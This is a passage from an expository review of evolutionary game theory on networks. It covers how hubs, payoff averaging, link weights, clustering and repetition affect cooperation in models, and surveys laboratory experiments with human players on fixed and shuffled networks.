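This explanation relies on hubs being linked to one another. Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco concluded in 2006 that such links are enough to sustain cooperation. In networks that grow as theirs did, the oldest players tend to become hubs and to link to each other. In *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2009) studied a scale-free network without this pattern and found that cooperation did poorly. They ruled out the unequal degrees and the high clustering as causes, and attributed the result to the missing links between old players.

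Hubs do not always help cooperators. Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, changed how players update their strategies and found more cooperation on random and small-world networks than on scale-free ones. They concluded that unequal degrees may be neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread cooperation. They also cited an experiment in which people did not cooperate more on a network with unequal degrees.

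### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

The hubs in the example are powerful because they add up what they earn from 50 partners. If players average their earnings instead, the cooperating hub earns only 0.98 per partner. A defector whose only partner is that hub earns 1.5, so the hub may copy the defector. Adding payoffs makes sense when each extra partner brings extra dealings, while averaging makes sense when players divide a fixed amount of time among their partners.

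Averaging payoffs over partners also reduces the benefit of helping a well-connected player. A player whose only partner is a hub with 50 partners bears the full cost c of helping it, but raises the hub's average payoff by only b/50. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) points out that averaging therefore makes cooperation less favorable for most players on stars and scale-free networks, since most have few partners.

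*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) distinguishes cooperators' help that one neighbour can use without leaving less for another, such as information, from help that neighbours have to divide. On a regular graph the distinction only rescales the benefit, but when degrees are unequal it determines whether a hub's help is worth more in total than that of a player with one partner.

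In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, extra links reduced cooperation when players added their payoffs but increased it when they averaged them. Cooperation was more common with added payoffs, but the gap narrowed as links increased. Ichinose and Sayama simulated 5,000 players with an average of 4 to 16 links each. All players started as defectors, and cooperators appeared only through occasional random changes of strategy.

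Ichinose and Sayama explained both trends by what happens to the first few cooperators. When players add up their payoffs, a new cooperator with few links faces fewer defectors and can more easily start a cluster. When players average their payoffs, extra links help a rare cooperator by raising its chance of having another cooperator as a partner. That benefit ends once cooperators are common, because extra links then mainly expose them to defectors. In runs that started with half the players cooperating, the average degree made less difference.

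The benefit from hubs also depends on cooperators losing almost nothing when they help. Under Nowak and May's payoffs, a cooperating hub with 50 defecting partners earns zero, but in a donation game it would lose c for each partner, or 50c in total. When Ichinose and Sayama switched to the donation game, cooperation dropped sharply under both ways of counting. The earlier pattern remained only at b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, where the recipient gains 11 times what the helper loses.

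### The average partner has more partners

For the donation game with death-birth updating and weak selection, Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, found that unequal degrees make cooperation harder. The condition replaces the average degree with the average degree of a player's neighbours:

b/c > average degree + (variance of degree)/(average degree).

The average neighbour has more partners than the average player because players with many partners are counted as neighbours more often. Suppose half the players have two partners and half have 18. The average degree is 10, but nine links out of ten lead to a player with 18 partners, so the average neighbour has 16.4. Under death-birth updating, a dead player's neighbours compete to fill the empty place. The benefit from a cooperator's one extra cooperating neighbour therefore has to cover the cost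 of helping 16.4 partners instead of 10, so b/c must exceed 16.4.

With an average degree of 10, the critical ratio is 10 on a regular network and 11 on a large random one. On a typical scale-free network, the ratio grows without limit as the population grows, because the largest hubs keep growing too. Konno's simulations of 600 to 700 players agreed well with the condition. However, the simulated scale-free networks had much more equal degrees than typical ones, so the simulations did not test the prediction of unlimited growth.

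Konno adds up each player's payoffs, as Santos and Pacheco do, so this cannot explain why hubs helped cooperators in one study and hurt them in the other. The studies differ in how much a player loses by helping a defector, in the update rule and in the strength of selection. Konno attributes the disagreement to such differences in the game.

The neighbours' average degree does not determine the outcome either. Allen and colleagues compared it with the exact critical ratios for their random networks, using averaged payoffs. It was a reasonable guide for many of the networks, but networks with the same value could have very different critical ratios. Even a full list of degrees is not enough. For example, two networks of six players can have different critical ratios even though the players in each have 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 partners. In both networks, three chains meet at the best-connected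 player. The chains contain one, two and two further players in one network, and one, one and three in the other.

### Strong and weak links

All links so far have counted equally, but people spend much more time with some partners than with others. In a weighted network, the weight of a player's link to a partner determines how much their game counts toward the player's average payoff. Under death-birth updating, it also affects how likely the partner is to replace the player when the player dies.

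Allen and colleagues gave every player one strong partner, with a link of weight w, and let all other links have weight 1. If each player has k ordinary partners as well, the critical ratio in a large population is

(b/c)* = (w + k)²/(w² + k).

They also derived a formula for a complete graph in which everyone has one strong partner. The table applies both.

| Weight of the strong link | 4 partners, large population | 20 partners, large population | Complete graph of 100 players |
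|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 20.0 | no ratio suffices |
| 5 | 2.3 | 13.1 | no ratio suffices |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 62 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.2 |

As the strong link gains weight, the critical ratio falls towards 1, where selection favours any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. When one member of a strong pair dies, the other's offspring usually replaces it, so the two nearly always share a strategy and a cooperator's help goes mostly to another cooperator.

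The complete graph has a density of 1 in every row. With a weight of 100, each player spends about half its time with the strong partner and half with the other 98, and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4.1 is enough to favor cooperation. A link adds the same amount to density whether two players meet daily or once a year, so density can be a very misleading measure of such a population.

Allen and colleagues analyzed two animal networks, one of associations among Grevy's zebras and the other among Asiatic wild asses. Both networks are dense and behave like well-mixed populations if every observed association counts as a link, but they can favour cooperation if preferred companions count fully and other associations count very little.

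### Effective degree

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, expressed this idea as a single number for a whole network. They considered networks in which all players spend the same total time interacting but may divide it differently among their partners.

The Simpson degree measures how concentrated a player's time is among its partners. It is 1 divided by the probability that two independent random picks, weighted by time spent, choose the same partner. A player who divides its time equally among four partners has a Simpson degree of 4. If it spends 70% of its time with one of them and 10% with each of the others, the probability is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the Simpson degree is 1.9.

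The effective degree is a weighted harmonic mean of the players' Simpson degrees, which is the inverse of their average inverse. A player gets more weight if two random walks that start from their position take longer to meet again. On a large network, selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the effective degree. In a small population, the effective degree replaces k in the formula for regular graphs.

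One example is a network of 30 players that grew by preferential attachment, as scale-free networks do, and has an average degree of 5.6. Allen and colleagues weighted its links so that every player's time added up to the same total, and found an effective degree of 2.47. The critical ratio is therefore 2.8, whereas using the average degree in the formula would give 8.3.

Cooperation can succeed even on networks with a very high average degree, because small values dominate a harmonic mean. Suppose half the players form a ring, the other half form a complete graph, and very weak links join everyone in one half to everyone in the other. About three quarters of all possible links exist. As the population grows, the average degree grows without limit, but the effective degree approaches 4, the harmonic mean of 2 (for the ring) and infinity (for the complete graph).

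Some link weights bring the effective degree close to 1. Suppose a million players form a ring, each spending nearly all their time with one of their two neighbours, and very weak links connect the ring to a complete graph of 10,000 players. The average Simpson degree is about 100 because the few players in the complete graph have many partners. But almost every player in the ring has an effective degree close to 1, so selection favours cooperation at almost any benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.

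Allen and colleagues proved that under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperation if all players have the same total contact time, just as in a well-mixed population. They asked whether unequal totals could change this, and Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that they can. On any network with at least six players and a path that visits all of them, which includes every complete graph of that size, some choice of weights allows selection to favour cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.

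In Chowdhury's construction, six players on a path form two groups of three. One player in each group is rarely replaced, because its partners send almost all their offspring elsewhere. The other two keep receiving copies of its strategy, so the whole group soon plays the same strategy. Members of a cooperating group earn about b − c, and members of a defecting group earn about zero. Most offspring replace someone with the same strategy, so helping a neighbour no longer helps a rival. This protection requires some links to be far stronger than others. Chowdhury cites earlier calculations that found no advantage for cooperators on any network of three to eight players with equally strong links.

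### Joining groups that fail alone

Strong and weak links often follow group boundaries, with many contacts inside a group and few between groups. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, asked what happens when groups in which selection opposes cooperation become connected. They assumed death-birth updating, weak selection and averaged payoffs. In their simplest case, everyone in a group of n players is linked to everyone else in it. Their approximations for large groups give these critical ratios for n = 100:

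| Network | Approximate critical ratio | With groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One group | no ratio suffices | no ratio suffices |
| Two groups, one link between them | n² | 10,000 |
| Two groups, joined through one go-between | 2n²/5 | 4,000 |
| Two groups, joined through a chain of two go-betweens | 4n | 400 |
| Five groups in a ring | 5n/3 | 167 |

Joining the groups helps partly by lowering density, since each player then interacts with a smaller share of the population. Two groups joined by one link contain just under half of all possible links, about the density at which cooperation becomes possible on regular graphs. The formula for a regular graph with 2n players and n − 1 partners each gives (n − 1)², or 9,801 for groups of 100, almost the same as the figure in the table. The two calculations also agree for a ring of large groups.

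With two go-betweens between groups of 100, the critical ratio is about 400, whereas a regular graph of the same size and density would have a critical ratio of about 3,300. The arrangement of the links therefore lowers the critical ratio about eightfold, in addition to the effect of lower density. Even so, 400 is far more than most acts of help could achieve, and Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may not be enough for very large groups.

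They found the same pattern in less tidy networks. Adding a few links between random networks of 40 players usually made cooperation easier, though less so if one of the networks strongly favoured spite. They also split four real friendship networks (two of schoolchildren, one of high-school students and one of karate club members) into communities. In every case, the whole network was better for cooperation than any of its communities alone. A community cut out of a network is smaller and usually denser than the whole, so density may account for much of this result as well.

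### Do triangles help?

Many theorists expect clustering to help cooperators, and simulations by Ifti and colleagues and by Vukov and colleagues gave some support to that view.

Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, found the opposite under weak selection. They examined all 112 connected networks of six players with death-birth updating. For each network, they counted the starting positions from which selection could favour a lone cooperator. They also calculated how much more likely a cooperator's neighbours are to cooperate than its competitors' neighbours are, which determines whether b can outweigh c.

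Cooperation did better by both measures on networks with fewer links and on those with less clustering. Sparse networks also tend to have few triangles, so Bhaumik and Masuda controlled for average degree. The correlation with clustering remained negative, at −0.23 for the number of starting positions and −0.46 for the difference between neighbours. They do not know why their result contradicts the usual view, but suggest it may be because they studied the chance of taking over under weak selection, while most earlier researchers studied how long mixtures of strategies last under strong selection.

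These correlations are modest. Clustering accounts for about 5% of the variation that average degree leaves unexplained in one measure, and about 21% in the other. Clustering has no effect on the critical ratio on regular graphs, so the correlation must come from networks with unequal degrees. Bhaumik and Masuda controlled for average degree but not for this inequality, which could be part of the cause. A population of six is also unusual, because even the sparsest network connecting all six players has a density of one third.

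Their results for larger networks concern clustering around a lone cooperator's starting position, not across the whole network. On random networks of 30 to 100 players and scale-free networks of 15 to 100, the critical ratio tended to be higher when the cooperator's partners were also partners of one another. In a network of 71 lawyers at one firm, the relation was weak and ran in the opposite direction.

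## Does sparser interaction help in other games?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In other games, the best choice depends on what the partner does, on what happened in earlier rounds, or on the number of links. Having fewer partners can then matter much less or even reduce cooperation.

### The snowdrift game

Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Clearing it takes effort c, and getting home is worth b to each driver, with b greater than c. If both shovel, they share the work and each gains b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gains b − c and the other gains b. If neither shovels, both get nothing. Each driver therefore does better to shovel (cooperate) if the other stays in the car, and to stay in the car (defect) if the other shovels.

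If x is the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, a cooperator earns b − c + cx/2 on average and a defector earns bx. Each strategy does better when it is rare, so the population settles where the two payoffs are equal:

x = 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c).

The ratio r measures the cost of cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1. With b = 5 and c = 1, r is 0.11 and 89% of players cooperate. Raising c to 4 increases r to 0.67 and reduces the share of cooperators to a third.

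Cooperators survive in this game without a network, and in 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that a grid often lowers their share. Hauert's tutorial *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004), published alongside their paper, explains the work. The simulations covered grids with three, four, six and eight neighbours per player. According to EvoLudo, the result was qualitatively the same on all of them, whether players updated together or one at a time. When r was large, cooperators died out on the grid, although some always survive in a large well-mixed population.

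The shape of the clusters partly explains this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators form compact blocks. In the snowdrift game, players do best by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators spread in thin branches among the defectors, while defectors invade solid areas of cooperators until only thin branches are left. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, note that these branches expose cooperators to exploitation.

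The payoffs show why isolated cooperators can survive at low r but not at high r. After rescaling, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1 + r from a cooperator, a cooperator earns 1 − r from a defector, and two defectors earn nothing. A lone cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns 4(1 − r), and each neighbour earns 1 + r from it, so the cooperator earns more than each neighbour if r is below 0.6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it would always earn less. In a large well-mixed population, a rare cooperator earns more than the defectors it competes with at every r below 1, because they have probably never met it and earn nothing.

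### Competing with one's own partners

Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, separated the harm that comes from helping a competitor from the benefit of clustering. They calculated what happens in a well-mixed population where each player has k partners and always plays the person it compares itself with. The others are drawn at random, so no clusters can form. The share of cooperators is then

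x = 1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1).

At r = 0.3, the baseline share of cooperators is 61% with eight partners and 50% with four, compared with 70% in an ordinary well-mixed population. In simulations on a 100-by-100 grid with four neighbours, cooperators always did better than the lower baseline, so clustering still helped them. But at high r they did worse than in the well-mixed population.

Hauert and Miękisz prefer the lower baseline because it isolates the effect of clustering. The ordinary baseline is more relevant to choosing between a sparse and a dense network, because moving to a sparse network introduces both clustering and the harm from helping competitors. On a dense network, a competitor is only one of many partners, so helping it does little harm.

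How much harm depends on the update rule. Under death-birth updating, competitors are usually not partners, while under birth-death updating they are. The replicator equation for large regular graphs, which Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for weak selection, gives these shares of cooperators in the snowdrift game:

- birth-death: 1 − r + (1 − 2r)/(k − 2)
- death-birth: 1 − r + (k + 1 − 2r)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

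| | Cheap cooperation (r = 0.3) | Expensive cooperation (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 70% | 30% |
| Birth-death, 10 partners | 75% | 25% |
| Birth-death, 4 partners | 90% | 10% |
| Death-birth, 10 partners | 82% | 41% |
| Death-birth, 4 partners | 100% | 66% |

Having fewer partners always helps cooperators under death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, it helps them when r is below one half and hurts them when r is above one half. Simulations by Hauert and Miękisz show the same pattern, although the formulas fit random networks better than grids. A 2009 review, *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, reports that spatial structure favours cooperation when the temptation to defect is low and inhibits it when the temptation is high. It also notes that Killingback and Doebeli found a benefit in 1996 in the hawk-dove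 game, which is equivalent to the snowdrift game.

According to *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011), four neighbours is the best number for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but the worst in the snowdrift game.

In the stag hunt, sparse networks under birth-death updating again help whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of the two. Two players who both hunt the stag earn 1 each, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a player who hunts hare earns *a* regardless of what the other does. In a well-mixed population, stag hunting spreads only if the share of stag hunters is above *a*. By the same equation, having four partners each lowers the required share from 30% to 10% when *a* = 0.3, but raises it from 70% to 90% when *a* = 0.7.

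Sparse networks can also change which strategy is stable. In *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak describe a game in which residents earn 1 from playing each other, a newcomer with a different strategy earns 2 from playing a resident, and the resident earns 3 from playing the newcomer. The newcomer's strategy spreads in a well-mixed population. On a network where everyone has three partners, it dies out because the newcomer competes mainly with its neighbours, who each earn 3 from playing it.

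### Sharing a pot

In a public goods game on a network, the links determine who shares a pot. Usually each player forms a group with all its partners, so a player with k partners plays in k + 1 games, one centred on itself and one on each partner. On a square grid, each player belongs to five groups of five and shares pots with 12 other players, despite having only four links.

Adding links therefore changes the game as well as the network. Suppose the pot grows threefold before the group divides it equally. Contributors get back all of their own contribution in a group of three, 60% in a group of five, and only 27% in a group of eleven. They get back less than they put in only when the multiplier is smaller than the group. If researchers compare networks at the same multiplier, extra links make cooperation harder both by reducing this return and by weakening the protection that clusters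 give cooperators. To isolate the effect of the network, researchers can compare networks at the same ratio of the multiplier to the group size, k + 1.

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, varied group size independently of degree by drawing each group at random from a player's neighbourhood. Degree then only sets the maximum group size, which is nine on a grid with eight neighbours. A cooperator gives up a payoff of c to produce a benefit that the group shares equally, and each additional cooperator can add more or less to that benefit than the one before. For example, yeast cells release an enzyme that turns their surroundings into food, and extra food is worth less to cells that have already eaten.

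Suppose the first cooperator produces a benefit b, c is 0.2b, and each further cooperator adds 80% as much as the one before. Hauert's equations for a well-mixed population then give:

| Players per group | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 6 | everyone defects |
| 4 | 36% cooperate |
| 3 | everyone cooperates |

As groups shrink, a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes one like the snowdrift game, and then stops being a dilemma. A sparse network can therefore help cooperators by keeping groups small, even if no clusters form. In Hauert's simulations, the effect of clustering again depended on the game. Spatial structure helped cooperators in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, though only over a limited range of payoffs, and often hurt them in games like the snowdrift game.

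### Meeting the same partner again

A player who will meet a partner again can reward cooperation and refuse to help a defector. This direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation even in a well-mixed population. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) combines it with sparse networks. Reciprocators in the model cooperate in the first round and continue as long as the partner does. Two reciprocators each earn b − c every round, while a reciprocator who meets a defector loses c only once.

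The table gives the critical ratio for a single reciprocator in a large population of defectors, under weak selection and death-birth updating.

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | 3 partners | 10 partners | 100 partners | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.72 | 28 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.83 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

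With barely more than one round, reducing the number of partners from 100 to three lowers the critical ratio from about 22 to less than 3. With ten rounds on average, the number of partners hardly matters.

Under birth-death updating, sparse networks help reciprocators get started but make them easier to displace. If the chance of another round is 10%, a lone reciprocator needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of 21 with three partners, compared with 28 in a well-mixed population. Once everyone is a reciprocator, keeping out a small group of defectors takes a ratio of 14.5 with three partners, compared with 10 in a well-mixed population.

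People with many partners may also make more mistakes, because they have more past behaviour to remember. Ohtsuki and Nowak assumed that the chance of making the wrong move rises with the number of partners, reaching 25% with ten partners and approaching 50% with very many. Under this assumption, the critical ratio in an endlessly repeated game with death-birth updating rises from 1.29 with three partners to 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with 100, so repetition no longer makes up for having many partners.

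### How far repetition can replace sparseness

Ohtsuki and Nowak allowed only two strategies, while Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, let whole families of strategies compete. In the simplest family, players can copy their partner's last move, do the opposite, always cooperate or always defect. Players usually imitate successful neighbours, much as in death-birth updating, but occasionally try a random strategy from the family. Sun and colleagues counted cooperation as successful if players cooperated more than half the time in the long run.

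If t is the one-shot critical ratio of a network, endless repetition without errors changes it to

(5t + 1)/(t + 5).

This formula compresses large differences between networks. A one-shot ratio near 1 stays near 1, but however large t becomes, the new ratio stays below 5. On networks where t is negative, so that selection favours spite in the one-shot game, the new ratio is positive if t is below −5. If players also take their own last move into account, the formula becomes (529t + 239)/(239t + 529), and the ratios are lower still. For 100 players, the two formulas give:

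| Partners per player | One-shot game | Players react to partner's last move | Players react to both players' last moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 2.41 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 3.61 | 1.94 |
| 40 | 196 | 4.88 | 2.19 |
| 50 | no ratio suffices | 5.00 | 2.21 |
| 99 (complete graph) | no ratio suffices | 5.26 | 2.25 |

Going from four partners to 40 makes the critical ratio 46 times as large in the one-shot game but only doubles it in the repeated game. Sparse networks are still better for cooperation when the game is repeated, but by much less, and an ordinary benefit can be enough even when everyone plays everyone. Small groups are an exception because t is −(N − 1) on a complete graph, so if players react only to their partner's last move, repetition cannot favour cooperation with six players or fewer. With seven players, the critical ratio is 29.

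The gain for this family disappears if players sometimes make the wrong move, however rarely. Two players who copy each other's last move then eventually cooperate only half the time on average, and so do two who always do the opposite of each other's last move. The population can cooperate more than half the time only if unconditional cooperators outnumber unconditional defectors, and the critical ratio returns to its one-shot value. On the complete graph, cooperation becomes impossible again.

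Ohtsuki and Nowak's reciprocators kept some advantage despite errors because they competed only with defectors. How much errors matter therefore depends on which strategies are available. Players who also react to their own last move still benefit from repetition when errors are rare, but at higher error rates repetition makes cooperation harder than in the one-shot game. Sun and colleagues also found that longer memory helps cooperation when partners are likely to keep meeting, but helps little when relationships are short.

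### When more links raise the risk

In an epidemic, a person with many contacts has more reason to take precautions. *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading* (Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour, 2026) combines a public goods game with a disease that people can catch repeatedly. Cooperators contribute 1 to each of their groups' pots, and infected players lose 10 in each game. Cooperating also cuts a player's chances of catching the disease from a given contact and of passing it on by 99% each.

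Noori and colleagues found that more links led to more cooperation and less disease on random networks of 1,000 players. This held whether they adjusted the multiplier for group size or kept it at 1.5, even though contributors with more links got back a smaller share of each contribution when it was fixed. Extra links would favour defectors if there were no disease, and the disease would spread further through them without the game. When the game and the disease are combined, extra links raise the risk of infection so much that cooperating becomes worthwhile.

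This kind of cooperation is largely self-protection. A cooperator who gets nothing back from others still avoids most infections, while a cooperator in the donation game has no such benefit. If cooperation eradicates the disease, this incentive disappears, and players go back to defecting if the multiplier is too low to sustain cooperation on its own.

The effect was weaker when the game was played on a different network from the one the disease spread on, because the players with the most influence over others' strategies were no longer those at most risk. Noori and colleagues also ran the model on two real networks: the friendships of 134 students at a French high school, who had an average of 6 links each, and the contacts among 410 visitors to a Dublin science gallery, who had an average of 13. Behaviour on these networks was still simulated, and the results were similar to those on artificial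 networks.

### Games that change with behaviour

Cooperation can also change the benefit of later cooperation, for example when people look after a shared resource. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, two players who both cooperate next play a game with a higher benefit, b₁. If either defects, they next play one with a lower benefit, b₂. Players update strategies by the death-birth rule, under weak selection.

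In the donation game, cooperators do better if the benefit of cooperation falls from b₁ to b₂ when a player defects. Two cooperators keep earning b₁ − c each, where c is the cost of cooperating, while a defector gets only b₂ from a cooperator. On one scale-free network with c = 1, selection favours cooperation in an unchanging game only if the benefit exceeds 9.92. If b₂ is 1 less than b₁, b₁ only has to exceed 6.84. Selection therefore favours cooperation when the benefit switches between 7 and 6, but opposes it when the benefit stays at either value.

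A large enough difference between the games can favour cooperation even on a complete graph. In a large population, b₁ − b₂ must be greater than 3c. With 100 players, b₁ = 7 and c = 1, b₂ must be below about 3.85. A player who defects then loses the more valuable game, much as a player who defects against a reciprocator loses its future help.

In the snowdrift game, the same change makes it harder for a lone cooperator to take over. A rare cooperator mostly meets defectors and so mostly plays the less valuable game, which lowers its payoff. The few defectors who meet a cooperator also earn less, but this has a smaller effect on average. On a large complete graph, the critical ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.25 + (b₁ − b₂)/2c. However, the change of games doesn't affect whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector.

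The study also calculated critical ratios for five real social networks:

| Network | Members | Average degree | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins that often associate | 62 | 5.1 | 0.08 |
| University karate club | 34 | 4.6 | 0.14 |
| Women in the American South, 1930s | 32 | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| Macaques that groom each other | 24 | 8.6 | 0.37 |
| Beetles that come within 3 cm of each other | 30 | 12.3 | 0.43 |

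Changing games made cooperation easier in the donation game and harder in the snowdrift game on these networks, as on the artificial ones. The effect had the same direction in the sparse dolphin network as in the dense beetle network, so its direction depended on the game, not the density.

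## Do people cooperate more on sparse fixed networks?

The players in these models copy successful neighbours or are replaced by a neighbour's offspring. People may choose differently, so several research teams have paid volunteers to play on networks. Each volunteer plays a Prisoner's Dilemma or a public goods game with a few anonymous neighbours for many rounds. In most of these experiments, a player makes one choice per round that applies to every neighbour, and then sees what the neighbours did. At the end, the volunteers exchange their points for money.

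People on a sparse fixed network have few partners and keep the same ones. To separate the effects of these two features, some teams added a shuffled control, in which players have the same number of partners but get new ones each round. If people cooperate more on the fixed network than in the control, lasting partnerships must be the reason. This comparison doesn't measure how having more partners affects cooperation, and few teams have varied that number.

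### The early experiments

*Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007) compared three networks on which groups of 18 people played 80 rounds. The first was a ring where each player was linked to the two nearest players on either side, the second was the same ring with a few links redirected, and the third was random. Players had four partners on average in all three. People cooperated less on the ring with redirected links than on the other two.

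Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, re-examined these results and doubted that the networks caused the difference in cooperation. The gap between the networks was about as large in the first 20 rounds as later, and groups that cooperate more at the start tend to keep doing so. Treating all 80 rounds as separate evidence therefore exaggerates the difference.

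Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, varied the size and shape of neighbourhoods. They found that players hardly imitated successful neighbours, and that some kinds of neighbourhood produced less cooperation than groups with no spatial structure. Their earlier paper, *Local and Group Interaction in Prisoners' Dilemmas*, reported that players on a circle cooperated less than players in groups where everyone interacted with everyone.

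Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4-by-4 grid whose opposite edges were joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. This is a donation game in which helping costs €0.10 and gives the neighbour €0.30, with €0.10 added to every payoff.

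In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the positions changed at random every round. Cooperation began at 70.0% on the fixed grids and 70.6% on the shuffled ones, and it declined similarly on both. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) reanalysed the same data and reports median earnings of €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones. Each player would have earned €10 if everyone had always defected and €30 if everyone had always cooperated, so the medians imply that people cooperated roughly a quarter of the time in both conditions.

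In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) copied Nowak and May's model as closely as they could. They wanted a grid large enough for clusters to form, so they put 169 people on a 13-by-13 grid with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other outcomes paid nothing.

Grujić and colleagues had the same people play 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with shuffled neighbours, and finally 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours. In the first part, cooperation started above 50%, then fell and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% throughout the shuffled part, then started at 32% in the last part and fell again. All three parts ended at about the same low level. Fixed neighbours raised cooperation at the start, when people seem to have tried to establish it, but the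 effect did not last. In simulations of the same grid where players always copied the best earner nearby, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting positions.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. On a single day, 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 played on computers at 42 Spanish schools. 625 pupils were on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 were on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the experiment by Grujić and colleagues.

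Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along nearly identical curves. It was low from the start of the 59 shuffled rounds, but pupils always played these second, so some of the difference at the start may reflect what they had already learned. On the uneven network, cooperation did not differ significantly between pupils with few neighbours and pupils with many, although there were too few well-connected pupils to measure their behaviour precisely.

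Suri and Watts ran an online public goods game with 24 players per network. Each player had five partners, but the links were arranged in five ways, from four separate groups of six to a random network. In the separate groups, all of a player's partners were also partners of one another, while in the random network few were. Contributions fell in the same way over ten rounds on all five networks and did not differ significantly between them in any round.

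In further runs, Suri and Watts let a computer play four of the 24 positions. The people around these four contributed more when the four always contributed everything, and less when they contributed nothing. Neither effect was consistently stronger where partners were linked to one another. In another set of runs, the four generous players sat in two adjacent pairs. People two links away from them contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in runs without generous players. Generosity thus affected direct neighbours but did not spread further, whereas cooperation does in the models.

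### Raising the benefit above the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier teams had chosen payoffs too low for their networks. In theory, a fixed network helps only if b/c > k, and most earlier experiments did not meet that condition. They therefore put people on a ring, linking each to the nearest k/2 players on either side. Cooperating cost c = 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. After each round, players saw the choices and earnings of all their neighbours, which they would need in order to copy the successful ones.

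In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight people, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Seven sessions had fixed neighbours and six had shuffled ones. Cooperation started at similar levels in both, then stayed high on the fixed ring but drifted down in the shuffled sessions. For a session of average size, a regression estimates second-half cooperation at about 76% with fixed neighbours and 58% with shuffled ones (p = 0.039). The result also holds when each session counts as a single observation (p = 0.032).

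For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online, in sessions of about 24, to play 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They set k and b/c each to 2, 4 or 6, which gives nine combinations:

| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neighbours | equal to k | **above k** | **above k** |
| 4 neighbours | below k | equal to k | **above k** |
| 6 neighbours | below k | below k | equal to k |

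They ran four sessions of each combination. For the three in which b/c exceeded k, they also ran four sessions with shuffled neighbours. The next table gives the results. Cooperation rates are calculated from the team's regressions for a session of average size, and assortment (p − q) is the average over all rounds.

| | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 15 | Assortment | Cooperators' earnings compared with defectors', per round |
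|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, b/c above k | 65% | 53% | 0.14 | 7 points less |
| Fixed neighbours, b/c equal to or below k | 61% | 36% | about 0 | 43 points less |
| Shuffled neighbours, b/c above k | 61% | 42% | about 0 | 25 points less |

When b/c was above k, cooperation dropped in the early rounds and then levelled off. In the other fixed networks it kept falling. Cooperation in the final round was significantly higher above this threshold than at or below it (p = 0.002), and combinations exactly at the threshold had no more cooperation than those below it. The shuffled sessions show that having few partners and b/c above k does not sustain cooperation if the partners keep changing.

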